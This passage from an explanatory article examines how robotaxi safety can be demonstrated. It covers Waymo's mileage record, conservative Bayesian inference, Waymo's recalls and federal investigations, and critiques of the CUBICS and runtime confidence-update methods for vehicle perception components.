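Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to 275 million, but they don't meet the calculation's conditions. The calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's headline category of serious crashes combines fatal crashes with others. The calculation also requires a single, unchanging system. The fleet covered roughly 12 million miles a month from the end of 2024 to June 2026, so a new version would need almost two years to reach 275 million. Waymo replaces its software much faster, and the releases covered by its school-bus recall span only eleven weeks. At the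 same monthly rate, eleven weeks without a death would show only that the fatality rate is at most nine times the human one.

Injury crashes are far more common, so a few weeks of driving are informative about them. A new version also shares most of its code with the old one, so starting again from zero discards too much evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets developers update their existing beliefs with evidence from miles driven. It usually requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one for a robotaxi. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements of prior belief and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from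 Road Testing* (2019).

Let p be the human fatality rate and ε a stricter engineering goal. Let θ be the developers' confidence, before the new version has driven anywhere, that it meets the goal. In the worst case, a version that meets the goal only just does so, and every other version is slightly worse than human drivers. A clean record is then as weak as possible at telling them apart. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the version is at least as safe as human drivers is

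θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose the goal is a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes, and tests, hazard analysis and the record of earlier versions justify 90% confidence that a new version meets it. Of 1,000 such versions, 900 would meet the goal and 100 would miss it. If each drove 76 million miles, about 828 of the 900 and 44 of the 100 would have no fatal crash. Of those 872 versions without a fatal crash, 95% would meet the goal.

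| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

At 90%, the development evidence reduces the required distance by about 200 million miles compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure. At 50%, the method requires more miles than their figure because it assumes nothing favourable about the other half.

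The result depends mostly on θ, which developers can't establish from road data in time. If they claim 90% when only 80% is justified, 76 million miles without a fatal crash support 89% confidence instead of 95%. If a fatal crash does occur, confidence falls to zero, because the least favourable assumption is then that every good version is perfect, and a perfect version could not have caused the crash. To avoid this, developers have to add an argument that no version can have a fatal crash rate below some minimum.

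For a new version, θ has to include confidence that the changes did not reduce safety. Waymo's school-bus recall suggests that this is hard to establish.

### Recalls and investigations

The December 2025 recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles that drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then moved on to clear the way in case they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. By this account, the sensors worked throughout, so the fault was in the decision, not in perception.

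The recall starts with the release of August 20, 2025, so a change in that release may have introduced the fault. Waymo knew of no collisions, so the crash record did not reveal it. The criterion for compliance with traffic rules, which includes minimum scores on groups of test scenarios, should have caught it, but a scenario that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the problem. Outsiders found it. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports, and the school district in Austin, Texas, then listed 19 violations. One car drove past while a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

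Waymo updated the software by November 17, 2025, and its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that the Austin district counted at least five violations after the update. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is investigating the same behaviour, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The evidence that the update worked therefore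 seems to have been as incomplete as the evidence for the original release.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads the cars could slow down after detecting standing water but fail to stop. It is unclear whether they misjudged the water's depth or judged it correctly and drove on. Waymo first responded by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps, so the gap was probably in the hazard analysis or in the limits of the operational design domain. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

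Perception is a more likely cause in the freeway recalls. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove onto freeway sections closed for construction. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the planned update was meant to help the cars avoid entering such zones and detect when they were in one. So the cars may not have recognised the closures, but the published accounts don't show whether this or a planning error was the cause. The crash comparison could not have exposed the problem because its benchmark excludes freeways.

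Waymo restricted freeway driving in May while it worked on a fix. It must have resumed later, because California banned its cars from freeways in November after a series of incidents in construction zones. The company then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall, for cars that enter a closed lane and keep going. It had not finished a remedy as of November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

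A second recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer, which clearly contributed to the collision. There is no public information on whether the software stopped tracking the officer too soon or the planner misinterpreted the situation. Collision avoidance tests start with another road user doing something surprising, so they could easily leave out an officer who becomes hidden behind a truck. Waymo completed the update on November 6.

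NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before impact. If so, perception worked, and the open question is whether the car approached too fast. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, so the car could have stopped in time from about √(17² − 6²), or 16 miles an hour, and driving one mile an hour slower might have been enough to avoid hitting the child.

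BGR counted the school-bus recall as Waymo's fourth in two years. The three before it followed collisions with a pickup truck under tow, a utility pole, and gates and chains across roads. In several of the later cases, Waymo or the authorities acted on behaviour that had not yet injured anyone. Had they relied on injury counts, a recall would have come much later, if at all.

### CUBICS and performance by situation

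Road data can also support a claim about a single component if the developers record that component's successes and failures separately. *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, is a method for doing so in shadow mode, where a network processes live sensor data without influencing the car.

1. Engineers divide the domain into situations. Rain or no rain, strong or light wind, and day or night make eight.
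2. For each situation they keep an opinion, in subjective logic, on whether the component fulfils its safety contract.
3. Every observed success or failure updates the opinion for the situation in which it happened. If the car is only 80% sure that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.
4. The method weights the opinions by how often each situation occurs and combines them into one.

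The first test was a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates moved towards the true rates and stayed uncertain for rare situations. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. However, the simulation always supplied the current situation to the method, so it did not test how the method splits observations.

The second test used a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 labelled street images from the BDD100K dataset:

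| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall recall figure does not show the severe weakness in fog. Recall in fog was measured on only 22 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. The developers should collect more foggy images or keep the car out of fog at dawn and dusk.

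*CUBICS* also presents its combined estimate as more honest than the simple average. Both are 65.3%, but the combined estimate is 21 times as uncertain, as if it came from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. This comparison is less convincing because, if the people in the images are independent samples from the road, the usual margin around the simple average is already correct, however much the recall varies between situations. The extra uncertainty comes from the rules of subjective logic. A better reason to distrust the narrow margin is that one image often shows several people, who share its light and weather.

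Splitting observations between situations can also let results from one situation distort the estimate for another. Suppose that on clear days the car's software always gives a 1% probability to fog at dawn. About 42 of the 4,242 people in the clear daytime images would then count towards fog. The expected recall in fog would double, from 25% to 51%, without the detector finding any more people in fog. The uncertainty given by the method's formula would also fall by more than half, from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong figure would look better supported. In a related test, the researchers deliberately moved clear-day results into the wrong situations, and the estimates rose. They still consider the method robust because the riskier situations kept their place in the ranking, but a correct ranking isn't enough to set a limit on the risk in fog.

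The paper acknowledges other limits. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. Old observations count as much as new ones even if performance has changed, and situations that nobody defined go undetected. The method also treats failing to detect a distant, half-hidden person the same as failing to detect someone in front of the car. It is meant for field data, but neither test used any.

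### Revising confidence while the car drives

Fraunhofer IKS also developed a faster method that updates the confidence in a safety argument during the drive. It attaches a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the argument. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim.

The claim in the worked example is that a detector finds traffic cones reliably, so that the car recognises roadworks. The test evidence is that the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. While the car drives, a monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor calculates an opinion from the number of violations.

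The update has two steps. The first adds the ten frames to the earlier evidence, as in ordinary statistics. The second penalizes violations by moving part of the belief in the claim to disbelief. If three of the ten frames are violations, the first step barely changes belief in the claim, from 0.956 to 0.955. The disbelief from the ten frames is 3/12, or 0.25. If the penalty moves that fraction of the belief, 0.72 remains. This departure from Bayesian updating is deliberate, so that belief reacts quickly to violations.

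*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* tests its method in the CARLA driving simulator with a YOLOv8 detector. In one scene, the detector failed on several cones, probably because they hid one another, and belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive because the monitor had collected little evidence. The paper shows these results as curves for a few scenarios, but it doesn't report how many dangerous failures the monitor caught early or how often it raised a false alarm.

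After a penalty, the number is closer to an alarm level and no longer estimates recall. A fleet operator could use it to slow the cars or call in an engineer. Even for that purpose, the rule for counting successes needs correcting. A frame without cones counts as a success, so 10,000 frames of empty road would raise belief in the cone detector from 0.956 to 0.991. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although the same cones may appear in many of them.

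The monitor would be harder to use on a real road because the position of every cone, which the simulator provides, would have to come from another sensor or from people who label the recordings later. Labelling takes too long for an immediate warning, and if the other sensor misses the same cones as the camera, the monitor records the camera's miss as a success.
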